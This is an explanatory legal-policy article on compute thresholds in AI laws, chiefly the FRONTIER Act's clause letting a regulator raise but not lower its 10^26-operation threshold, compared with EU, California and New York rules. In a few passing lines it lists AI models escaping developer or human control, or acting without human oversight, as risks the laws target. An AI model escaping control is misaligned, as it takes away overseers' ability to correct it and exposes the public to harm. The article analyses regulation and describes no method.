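# Raise-only thresholds in AI law and the falling compute cost of AI capabilities

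## How a training-compute threshold decides which AI models are regulated

A compute threshold is the number of arithmetic operations used in training above which a law regulates an AI model. A developer that trains a model with more operations than the threshold takes on duties, such as publishing a safety plan, testing the model for dangerous abilities or reporting serious incidents. A developer that stays below the threshold has few or none of these duties. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). State laws in California, New York and Illinois set theirs at 10^26, ten times higher. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would set up federal oversight of advanced AI, also uses 10^26. Congress has not passed the bill as of December 2026.

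These laws aim at a small group of general-purpose systems, usually called frontier models, that might help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack, or that might escape their developer's control. To identify such models early, legislators chose to measure training compute, which is easy to calculate and has tended to rise with ability. But better methods keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires, while a threshold written into a statute stays fixed. The FRONTIER Act would also contain a raise-only clause, which would let the official in charge increase the threshold by regulation but not reduce it.

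### What an operation is and how developers count them

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, such as single additions or multiplications, used to train a model. Engineers usually speak of floating-point operations, or FLOP, because most AI training uses floating-point numbers, a computer's format for decimals. A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the developer feeds the model text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the training program adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next token better.

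Training compute is a count of operations, not a speed, although the two are easy to confuse because chip makers advertise operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, running at its top speed of 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, 10,000 of these chips would need a year to reach 10^26 operations, and in practice longer, since chips in a large cluster rarely run at full speed.

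A developer can estimate the total before switching on a single chip. For a dense language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, the usual approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two (one multiplication and one addition), and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

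Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

The model's training compute is 3.6 times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the California threshold. The EU would presume that the model poses "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for large-scale harm, but California would not classify it as a frontier model. To reach 10^26 operations, the developer would need about 1.1 trillion parameters with the same training text, or about 42 trillion tokens with the same number of parameters.

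The formula describes the main training run (pre-training). Developers then refine the model, for example by fine-tuning it on selected examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Heim and Koessler wanted the law to ignore the compute used in these later stages. They estimated it at around 1% of the pre-training total in most cases they knew of in 2024, and pointed out that a regulator would have to keep re-measuring it because developers and their customers refine the same model repeatedly. A recital of the EU act nevertheless counts fine-tuning, and even the generation of synthetic training data. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide to SB 53, the California total also includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The FRONTIER Act's wording is close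 to California's.

No official standard yet specifies how to calculate training compute. Heim and Koessler did not think this mattered much, because the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, and a developer scaling at that rate soon exceeds any threshold by a wide margin. An error of 20% changes the legal result only for a model near the threshold.

### Why legislators chose compute

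The main reason is that researchers have found that a model's errors in predicting text fall along a smooth curve, called a scaling law, as developers add compute, with data and parameters to match. Practical abilities also improve with compute, though less evenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, and that performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 operations of training compute. A legislator can therefore expect a model trained with far more compute to be more capable on the whole, without knowing which abilities it will have.

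The other reasons are practical. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will take while still planning it, so a law can require notice before the model exists. Capability tests need at least a partly trained model, and users can't be counted until release. The calculation costs almost nothing, and outsiders, such as the company that rents out the chips, can check it without learning the developer's secrets. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. Supporters of SB 53 relied on this last point. A statement in the California Legislature's analysis of the bill describes companies at 10^26 as "spending hundreds of millions of dollars" on training their most advanced models.

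Heim and Koessler add that the measure is hard to evade, since a developer that cuts compute to get under the threshold will generally end up with a weaker model if the model's design and training method stay the same. A developer with a better method can use less compute without weakening the model. Heim and Koessler do not regard this as evasion, and they expect such progress to gradually loosen the link between a given amount of compute and a given level of risk.

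Heim and Koessler therefore defend compute only as a first filter. Crossing the threshold should bring a model to a regulator's attention and oblige the company to study its risks. The safety measures the company must then take should depend on closer evidence, especially tests of what the model can do. If a law attaches precautions directly to the compute number, regulators should be able to lift them once they prove unnecessary. Heim and Koessler grant that capability tests and risk estimates indicate danger better than compute does, but these are much harder to produce early and cheaply. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in 2024 that compute is a doubtful proxy for risk and that thresholds built on it could soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler accept some of the difficulties Hooker describes but reply that a crude measure can still be good enough to decide which models regulators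 should examine more closely.

That defence is persuasive for models above the threshold, where a later test can correct the filter's mistakes. It is weaker for models below the threshold, because nobody is obliged to test them further and a dangerous one may be noticed only when something goes wrong. Setting the threshold somewhat too low is therefore safer than setting it somewhat too high.

### From the 2023 executive order to the present laws

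President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023 contained the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere. Companies planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations had to notify the federal government. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could use to run the model) and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), no model on the market had reached the threshold at the time, and the first to pass it was Grok 3, in February 2025. President Trump had already revoked the order by then.

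In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which set a threshold of 10^26 operations and, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, also required that the training cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024 with a lower threshold of 10^25. California returned to 10^26 in SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, and which replaced the training-cost test with a test of the developer's revenue.

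New York's RAISE Act originally had a $100 million cost test and expressly covered distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a stronger model. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language, which Illinois then matched in SB 315. An earlier federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, also used 10^26 and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, added a revenue test for frontier developers. The Center for Data Innovation sees no strong technical basis for any of these definitions. The history supports that view for at least the 10^26 figure, since it began as a level above every model of 2023 and successive legislatures then adopted it.

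| Instrument | Training compute | Added revenue or spending test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 | None | Law, in force since August 2024 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | $500 million in annual revenue, for the strictest duties | Law, signed September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | $500 million in annual revenue, for the strictest duties | Law, amended March 2026 |
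| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Follows California | Law |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), July 2026 text | More than 10^26 | Large developer: revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months. Very large developer: above $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Bill, not law |

Sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on December 4 that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had a revised version that Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original with her, had not formally joined. The table uses figures from the July text.

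In Europe, exceeding the compute threshold creates a presumption, which the developer can rebut by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. In the American texts, the threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model, so a model trained with 10^26 operations or fewer is not a frontier model, whatever it can do.

The American revenue and spending tests only narrow the group of regulated companies. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out three tiers of duties in the July bill. Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new frontier model. Large ones would also write a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit, and very large ones would have to retain a licensed outside body to assess their risk controls. A company would enter any of these tiers only if it had trained, or begun to train, a model using more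 than 10^26 operations. One that had spent $10 billion on AI without doing so would have no duties under them. The report and framework would cover only frontier models, so a company that had crossed the threshold could still release a smaller model without either.

### Two kinds of error

Any single threshold will misclassify some models. Under-inclusion means leaving out models that pose the risk the law targets. For example, if the 400-billion-parameter model described above, at 3.6 × 10^25 operations, could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, the American laws would still not treat it as a frontier model. The California Legislature wrote in a finding attached to *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time."

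Over-inclusion is the opposite error: covering models that do not pose the risk. A company might use 2 × 10^26 operations to train a customer-service model that turns out to be weaker than systems the public has used for years without serious harm. The company would still have to produce the reports. The Center for Data Innovation calls this "a compliance tax" and adds that a regime meant for exceptional cases loses its focus as it fills with ordinary ones.

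If nothing else changes, raising the threshold means that the law covers fewer models that don't need regulation but misses more that do, and lowering it has the opposite effect. Heim and Koessler did not think it obvious whether a threshold should rise or fall over time. Regulators would have reason to raise it if experience showed that the models just above it were harmless, or if computing became cheap enough that many small developers exceeded it. They would have reason to lower it if better training methods let developers build equally capable models with less compute.

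A raise-only clause lets the regulator raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even as the compute needed for a given capability falls. Suppose that training a model with a dangerous ability takes 2 × 10^26 operations in the year a law passes and 5 × 10^25 some years later. If the threshold lies between these two figures, the law covers the first model but not the later one, and the regulator can't lower the threshold to include it.

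## The FRONTIER Act clause that lets a regulator raise thresholds but not lower them

The raise-only clause of the FRONTIER Act is section 3(f) of the July 2026 text from the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill is not law, so the official who would raise the thresholds does not exist yet. The wording leaves open whether that official could reverse an increase that turned out to be a mistake.

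### Who may raise the thresholds, and which ones

The official is the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post that the Secretary of Commerce would fill. According to the bill summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Under Secretary would have the authority to make rules under the act, receive incident reports, and license the outside bodies that assess the largest developers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a single line in the definitions creates the office. That line sets no term, so a new Secretary could presumably appoint someone with different views on how much to regulate.

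The Under Secretary could increase the compute threshold and also the amounts of money that separate the tiers of developer:

| Tier | Training compute | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties that begin at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | No test | No test | Report on each new frontier model; notice of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
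| Large frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, yearly independent audit, registration |
| Very large frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Assessment by a licensed outside body, with a report at least every six months |

A company would add its affiliates' revenue and spending to its own and recalculate the totals on the first day of each month. The totals cover three years, so $5 billion in revenue averages about $1.7 billion a year. Spending includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, however the company accounts for it. A company must pass both the revenue test and the spending test to enter a higher tier, so a start-up that had spent $3 billion but earned $40 million would stay in the lowest tier.

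Raising the compute threshold has a much larger effect than raising the money thresholds. Suppose a company has earned $8 billion and spent $12 billion on AI over three years, and its largest model took 4 × 10^26 operations. If the Under Secretary raised the top tier's spending threshold from $10 billion to $15 billion, the company would no longer need the licensed assessor but would still need its framework and yearly audit. If the compute threshold rose to 10^27, the company would have no frontier model and therefore no duties under the bill.

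Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million a day for disobeying. This power would not cover models below the compute threshold either, except that an order against one frontier model would also bind later models trained in substantial part on its outputs or weights.

### The standard, the review and the procedure

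The Under Secretary must set each threshold at the level "best calculated" to cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and to leave out the rest. In doing so, the Under Secretary is to take into account advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency, changes in the cost of training, inflation, and the effect on regulated companies.

Some of these factors favor raising the thresholds, and others favor lowering them. Inflation is a reason to raise the dollar amounts. Better hardware is a reason to raise the compute threshold, because it makes 10^26 operations cheaper and so brings smaller developers over the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. The Under Secretary would have to consider algorithmic progress but could respond to it only by declining to raise the threshold. Once a dangerous ability takes fewer than 10^26 operations, the best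 threshold under the bill's own standard is below 10^26, and the Under Secretary has no authority to set it there.

The bill's definitions also make the standard circular on a literal reading. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a *frontier model* will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or escaping human control. A frontier model is defined as one above the compute threshold, so no model below the threshold can present catastrophic risk, and a regulator applying the standard could never find the threshold too high. Any increase could be justified, because the models it exempted would no longer count as risks. A court would probably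 avoid this result by reading the standard to cover the listed harms whichever model might cause them, but the drafters could have prevented the problem by defining the harm separately from the model.

At least once every two years, the Under Secretary must review the thresholds, decide "whether an increase is warranted" and publish the decision and its basis on the Commerce Department's website. The clause does not require the Under Secretary to consider whether a decrease is warranted or to tell Congress if one is. The clause also leaves unclear whether the Under Secretary must raise a threshold after finding that an increase is warranted. Under paragraph (1), the Under Secretary "may" increase a threshold, but under paragraph (2), the Under Secretary "shall" set each one at the best level. A developer just above 10^26 could argue that "shall" entitles it to an increase once the evidence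 shows that models of its size are harmless.

Under the bill, the Under Secretary would raise thresholds through notice and comment, the ordinary federal process for making regulations. The Under Secretary would publish a proposed rule, invite and consider public comments, and publish a final rule with reasons. An increase could take effect no sooner than 180 days after final publication, and it would apply only to obligations arising from then on. A developer that had failed to report an incident before that date would still be liable.

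### Fixed floor or full ratchet

A raise-only clause can set a *fixed floor*, where the regulator may undo its own increases but may not go below the number in the statute, or a *full ratchet*, where the regulator can never lower a threshold it has raised. The FRONTIER Act creates at least a fixed floor, because nothing in it would let the Under Secretary set a compute threshold below 10^26. When the drafters wanted a power to revise in any direction, they used broader wording. The same section requires the Under Secretary to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks and "thereafter update as appropriate". The sponsors' summary also describes the threshold power as a power to "increase, by rule".

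The clause may go further and create a full ratchet, but this is harder to determine. Suppose that in 2028 the Under Secretary raises the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 operations because two years of reports show no danger from models between those figures. In 2030, a better training method produces a model that was trained with 4 × 10^26 operations and can plan and carry out a large cyberattack. The Under Secretary now wants to lower the threshold to 10^26, or at least to 3 × 10^26.

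The argument for a fixed floor starts from the bill's wording. The Under Secretary may increase "the threshold quantity of computing power specified in subsection (l) of section 2", which is 10^26. (The bill numbers its definitions instead of lettering them, but the letters correspond to the numbers in order, so this slip should cause no trouble.) A regulation can replace the statutory number while it is in force, but it cannot rewrite the statute. On this view, a new rule at 3 × 10^26 is still an increase over the number in section 2, and repealing the 2028 rule restores 10^26 without requiring a power to reduce the threshold.

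General administrative law supports that view. The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs how federal agencies make regulations, defines rulemaking to include amending and repealing a rule. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court relied on that definition when it explained that an agency uses the same procedure to repeal a rule as to issue it. The bill's standard also supports this view, since an official who must set the threshold at the best level could hardly be required to keep one that the evidence had shown to be wrong.

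A developer with a model at 4 × 10^26 operations would argue for a full ratchet, meaning that the Under Secretary cannot reverse an increase. By 2030 the threshold in force is 10^27, and in ordinary English a change from 10^27 to 10^26 is a decrease. Congress granted only a power to increase the thresholds and told the Under Secretary to review them only for that purpose. The developer could add that it relied on Congress's choice of verb when it planned its training runs.

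The argument for a fixed floor is stronger, especially if the Under Secretary simply repeals the earlier rule. A partial reduction to 3 × 10^26 is easier to challenge, though the Under Secretary could present it as a repeal followed by a new, smaller increase. The bill does not expressly permit either step.

| Threshold the Under Secretary wants, with 10^27 in force | Fixed floor | Full ratchet |
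|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^27 | Allowed | Allowed |
| 3 × 10^26 | Allowed | Not allowed |
| 10^26 | Allowed | Not allowed |
| 5 × 10^25 | Not allowed | Not allowed |

A court would have to choose between the two readings, and it would not have to defer to the Under Secretary's. Until 2024, federal courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, under a doctrine named after *Chevron* (1984). The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. Congress could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to the FRONTIER Act that lets the Under Secretary lower a raised threshold, but not below the statutory figure.

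Even with a fixed floor, a reversal would be slow. If the notice-and-comment process took nine months, the further 180 days would bring the total to about 15 months. A developer that released its model during those months would not have to publish the report that the bill requires at release, unless it later made a substantial modification. Any danger from the model could therefore continue after the regulator had corrected the threshold, particularly if the developer had published its weights for anyone to copy.

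### How the bill changed from June to November 2026

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated June 2. It was a much broader document of 269 pages, and it would have barred states from regulating AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. (Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law.)

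Under the draft, a company needed more than $50 million in gross revenue to count as even an ordinary frontier developer, which the Future of Privacy Forum singled out as a difference from the state laws. The threshold for a large developer was $500 million a year, according to Mollenkamp, who covered the draft for CQ-Roll Call. The July bill dropped the revenue test from the lowest tier and based the upper tiers mainly on spending. A company with almost no revenue would have been exempt under the draft. Under the July bill, only the compute threshold could exempt it, and it would have to report on any new model above 10^26 operations.

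The July bill narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk by requiring the harm to come from a single incident. The Future of Privacy Forum had noted that the draft, unlike the state laws, did not require this. Under the July bill, a model that contributed to many small harms would not meet the definition, so the Under Secretary would have less reason to keep a threshold low because of that model.

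Trahan then revised the bill without its original Republican co-lead. On November 19 she released a section-by-section summary of the updated version and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues reported on December 4 that the revision keeps independent verification, sets no binding federal safety standards and does not preempt stronger state laws. They did not discuss how its thresholds would change over time, so their account doesn't show whether Trahan kept the raise-only clause. LegiScan's record of H.R. 9925 still had the July wording.

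### Reasons for a raise-only rule and the objections to them

The sponsors have explained the purpose of the bill as a whole, but not of the raise-only clause. In the press release that accompanied the bill, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Obernolte said he wanted to focus oversight on "the largest developers and most advanced models" and to give developers "clear rules of the road". Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, wanted smaller innovators to spend their time building technology "instead of navigating unnecessary federal red tape". The sponsors' summary adds only that the Under Secretary should calibrate the thresholds to reach developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. The arguments that follow are inferences from these aims and from the way Congress usually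 delegates power.

**Small developers.** Franklin's concern leads most directly to a raise-only rule. A regulator that could lower the threshold might do so in small steps until the law covered university laboratories and young companies. Agencies have some incentive to do this, because the public will blame them for a disaster at an unregulated company but will rarely notice unnecessary paperwork. With a raise-only clause, a developer below 10^26 operations knows that only Congress can lower the threshold to cover it.

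But the bill already has a more precise way to protect small companies, because its heavier duties depend on revenue and spending tests that measure size directly. If the Under Secretary lowered the compute threshold to 5 × 10^25 and left those tests alone, a small developer above the new threshold would have to report on its models and safety incidents, but it would not need a framework, an audit or a licensed assessor. If even those duties were too much, Congress could restore the June draft's $50 million revenue test for the lowest tier. Preventing the regulator from lowering the compute threshold also protects large companies, since even the richest developer has no duties below it.

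A developer may commit money to chips and staff a year or more before a large training run begins, and it wants to know which duties will apply when the run ends. Under a raise-only clause, a model planned below the threshold will stay below it unless Congress lowers the threshold. Investors and customers also benefit from this predictability.

The notice-and-comment procedure, the 180-day delay and the rule against retroactive effect would already give developers warning of any change. Congress could also lengthen the delay for decreases alone, for example to a year, or exempt training runs that had already begun. The bill accepts regulatory change elsewhere, since the Under Secretary must review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year and may make them stricter. A company above the threshold therefore cannot be sure what its duties will be, but no regulator can lower the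 threshold to cover a company below it, however capable its models become.

One argument for the clause is that it limits delegated power. Lowering a threshold places new duties on private companies, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, while raising one only removes duties. One can reasonably hold that elected representatives should decide whether to add duties, and that an appointed official can safely remove them. A lawyer might add that courts have become more suspicious of agency power, so a one-way clause is less likely to lose in court.

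Recent cases do not support the legal half of this argument. The Constitution allows Congress to delegate decisions to an agency if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court applied that test to the charges that telephone companies pay to subsidize service in rural and poor areas. The challengers objected that Congress had set no numerical cap on what the Federal Communications Commission could collect. The Court upheld the charges by six votes to three because the statute made clear both the policy the agency had to pursue and the limits of its authority. The FRONTIER Act's clause states its policy and lists the factors to consider, so a power to move the threshold in both directions would very probably pass the same test. Setting a minimum for the threshold, such as 10^25, would make that power even more likely to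 pass.

*Loper Bright* does not require a one-way rule either. The Court acknowledged that Congress may give an agency discretion, which judges must then respect within its limits. But the decision makes unclear grants of power risky, because an agency can no longer count on a court to accept its interpretation. Clear words such as "increase or decrease" would therefore survive a court challenge more easily than the present clause, which leaves a judge to work out whether an official may reverse an increase.

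The democratic half of the argument is more persuasive, but it fits badly with the rest of the bill. The Under Secretary would decide what every safety framework must contain and which outside bodies may assess the largest developers. The Secretary could order a company to stop using its own model. The power to lower a threshold, and so ask a few more companies for a report on each new model, is modest by comparison. Raising a threshold also removes a protection from the public, who have no more say over the Under Secretary than the companies do.

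Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year, which suggests that a fixed threshold will cover more and more models. At that rate, the largest run grows tenfold in about 20 months and sixteenfold in the two years between the bill's compulsory reviews. If 10^26 marked the frontier when Congress chose it, ordinary models will soon reach it, and the Under Secretary will need to raise it. A legislator who expected the trend to continue might see no use for a power to lower the threshold.

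This argument confuses the size of the largest training run with the size of the smallest dangerous one. The two can move in opposite directions, since the leading companies may spend more and more while other companies reach last year's abilities with less and less. A higher threshold keeps the law focused on the leaders, but the bill is meant to address catastrophic risk, and a model that can help with a biological weapon does not become safer because a rival has trained a larger one. LawAI, a research institute for law and AI, made a related point in its comments on a draft report by a California policy group, arguing that improvements in computing and algorithms can make training-compute thresholds obsolete, so legislators should expect to update the numbers. A legislature that allows updates in only one direction assumes it already knows whether the growth of the largest training runs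 will matter more than the falling compute needed to train a dangerous model.

Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification of AI, praised the FRONTIER Act in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, but added, "Trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work." He was referring to the market for independent assessors, and the bill does require their methods to stay current. An assessor must explain how its methods will keep pace with technology, and the Under Secretary must revoke its license if those methods become obsolete. These provisions help only with very large frontier developers, which have already crossed the compute threshold, because models below the threshold have no assessor.

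The strongest argument for the clause concerns small developers, and the sponsors' statements come closest to making it. It justifies some limit on a regulator's power to lower the threshold, but a test of company size or a minimum threshold would serve the same purpose with less risk of missing dangerous models. None of the arguments justifies banning all reductions, because returning a raised threshold to 10^26 would bring in only companies that Congress had already chosen to regulate.

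### Why Congress's power to lower the number is a weak remedy

Defenders of the clause can reply that Congress can still lower the threshold itself. If algorithms improve so much that 10^26 is too high, Congress can amend the statute to say 10^25. The amendment would be one line long, because the number appears in only one definition.

The Congressional Review Act, a 1996 statute, gives Congress a fast way to cancel a new federal regulation, through a joint resolution that senators cannot filibuster. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10^27, Congress could use this procedure to restore 10^26. It must act within a limited period after receiving the rule, normally 60 days of session, and the President must sign the resolution unless two thirds of each house override a veto. In the example above, the Under Secretary and Congress discovered the mistake two years later, when the period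 would have run out. Congress also cannot use this procedure to lower the threshold below the figure in the FRONTIER Act.

Any other decrease would need an ordinary act of Congress, and the bill's own history gives mixed evidence of how quickly that can happen. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post from 2026, noted that the sponsors introduced the bill seven weeks after the June draft, which is fast for Congress on any subject. But introducing a bill is much easier than passing one. A LawAI commentary says Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill with preemption before he persuaded Trahan. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee more than four months after its introduction. Meanwhile, California, New York and Illinois had passed their own laws.

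Congress would also lack the information it needs to act. From January 2028, the Under Secretary would send it a yearly report on critical safety incidents, but the bill defines these incidents in terms of frontier models. An accident involving a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations would not have to appear in the report, however serious it was. The two-year review would not have to supply this information either, because the Under Secretary has to decide only whether to raise the threshold. Legislators would have to learn of the problem from news reports, academic research or the companies themselves.

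States could ordinarily compensate for this delay. California's legislature, for example, left room in SB 53 for later legislation on smaller companies' models. Section 9 of the July bill would restrict that option by prohibiting states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting, or transparency about catastrophic risk. The June draft's preemption would have ended after three years, but section 9 has no end date.

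The scope of section 9's prohibition is uncertain. The sponsors' summary lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the section's targets. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* describes the bill as taking precedence over new state laws, which might leave those three in force. But "new" could refer either to obligations that a state creates after the federal act or to any that go beyond the federal ones.

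It is also unclear how far states could regulate models below the compute threshold. Section 9 applies to any company that builds an AI model, whatever the model's size, but its parts on transparency and audits refer to catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as something only a frontier model can present. A state could therefore argue that it can still demand safety reports on smaller models. It would have more difficulty requiring companies to report an accident with a small model, because the part on incident reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without that limit.

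California now regulates models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Suppose the courts read section 9 broadly, the federal act displaces California's law, and the Under Secretary then raises the federal threshold to 10^27. Neither law would then cover models between the two figures. An appointed official would have ended regulation that a state legislature had enacted, and under a full ratchet the same official could not restore it.

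The version that Hashim and colleagues described in December avoids most of this problem because it would leave stronger state laws in place. Each state could then lower its threshold through its own procedure, and a developer that sells nationwide would have to comply with the strictest one. The states would still have to lower their thresholds, since all three now use 10^26.

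## How other AI laws and bills change their thresholds

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body, raise or lower its compute threshold. Under California's SB 53, a state department gives advice each year, but only the legislature can change the thresholds. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have let an agency change the compute threshold but not the spending threshold. H.R. 9363, a federal bill, would let one official decide which developers count as frontier developers.

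### The EU's power to move its threshold either way

Article 51(3) of the AI Act directs the Commission to amend the threshold of 10^25 operations "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the text as of July 27, 2026, lists algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as examples of developments that could justify a change. Amending the threshold can mean lowering it as well as raising it. If a new training method cut the compute needed for the most advanced capabilities to 2 × 10^24 operations, the Commission could lower the threshold to that level, whereas the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary could not lower that act's threshold.

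The Commission may also add benchmarks and other indicators of what a model can do, so it could supplement the compute threshold with a test of ability if compute became a poor measure of it. An American regulator with power to change only the compute threshold could not do this.

The Commission would make the change through a delegated act, a regulation that it adopts itself under authority from the EU's legislators. It must first consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, in which national governments vote, then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. Either can block the change, but Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority, which takes well over half of the governments. In its published FAQ, the Commission contrasts this power with the full legislative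 procedure that most amendments to the AI Act require.

Article 51 sets no date for a review, however, so the Commission can put off deciding whether a change has become necessary.

### EU decisions about single models

Because the EU threshold creates only a presumption, the Commission can correct a mistake about one model without changing the threshold. Article 52 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after its model crosses the threshold or the developer learns that it will. With the notice, the developer may argue that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model keeps its systemic-risk status and the associated duties.

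The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the act. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper published by LawAI, lists seven, including the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. The Commission adds in its answers that a model's autonomy and tool use can be decisive. A developer may ask for a reassessment six months after the decision, but only with new and detailed reasons.

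If a company trained a model with 4 × 10^24 operations and it matched the best systems on the market, the Commission could designate that model and leave the threshold at 10^25 for other models. The FRONTIER Act grants no equivalent power.

The Commission's designation power works best for models that equal the most advanced ones. The AI Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities". The drafters of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice, a set of commitments that developers can adopt to show compliance, wrote on artificialintelligenceact.eu that the core of the definition is a risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. If a model released in 2029 could guide an amateur through making a pathogen but was otherwise two years behind the most advanced models, its developer could argue that such a model no longer has high-impact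 capabilities, although the pathogen would be as deadly as before. The Commission could respond that Article 51 also allows designation for an equivalent *impact*, but it would be relying on a less certain part of the text.

### What the Commission has done with these powers

As of July 27, 2026, the Commission had not changed the threshold of 10^25. Legislators had amended other parts of the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus but left the threshold unchanged.

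Most of the political pressure was to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex, in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, that France and Germany wanted an increase to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, supported a revision together with a rebuttal mechanism. The drafters of the code's safety chapter had a related concern, as they had written its duties on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow them.

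In October 2025, the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, published an outside study by Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025). They proposed reviewing the threshold at regular intervals, with regulators and expert groups assessing the evidence between reviews. Article 51 sets no timetable for reviews.

In February 2026 the Commission drew up an internal list of priorities for its work on the act. They include a review of the compute threshold, according to the headline of LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The list gave low priority to the criteria for designating models, according to Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission still had not committed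 to a new number, although experts and governments had urged one and observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months. It is not clear that the Commission has designated any model below the threshold.

The Commission has had the power to raise or lower its threshold since 2024 and has never lowered it. This is weak evidence against the fear that a regulator with such a power would keep lowering the threshold until it covered small companies, because it comes from one regulator over two years, and European governments were asking for a higher threshold. But the EU's problem so far has been that the Commission uses its power too little, and allowing it only to raise the threshold would not fix that.

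### California's yearly advice to the legislature

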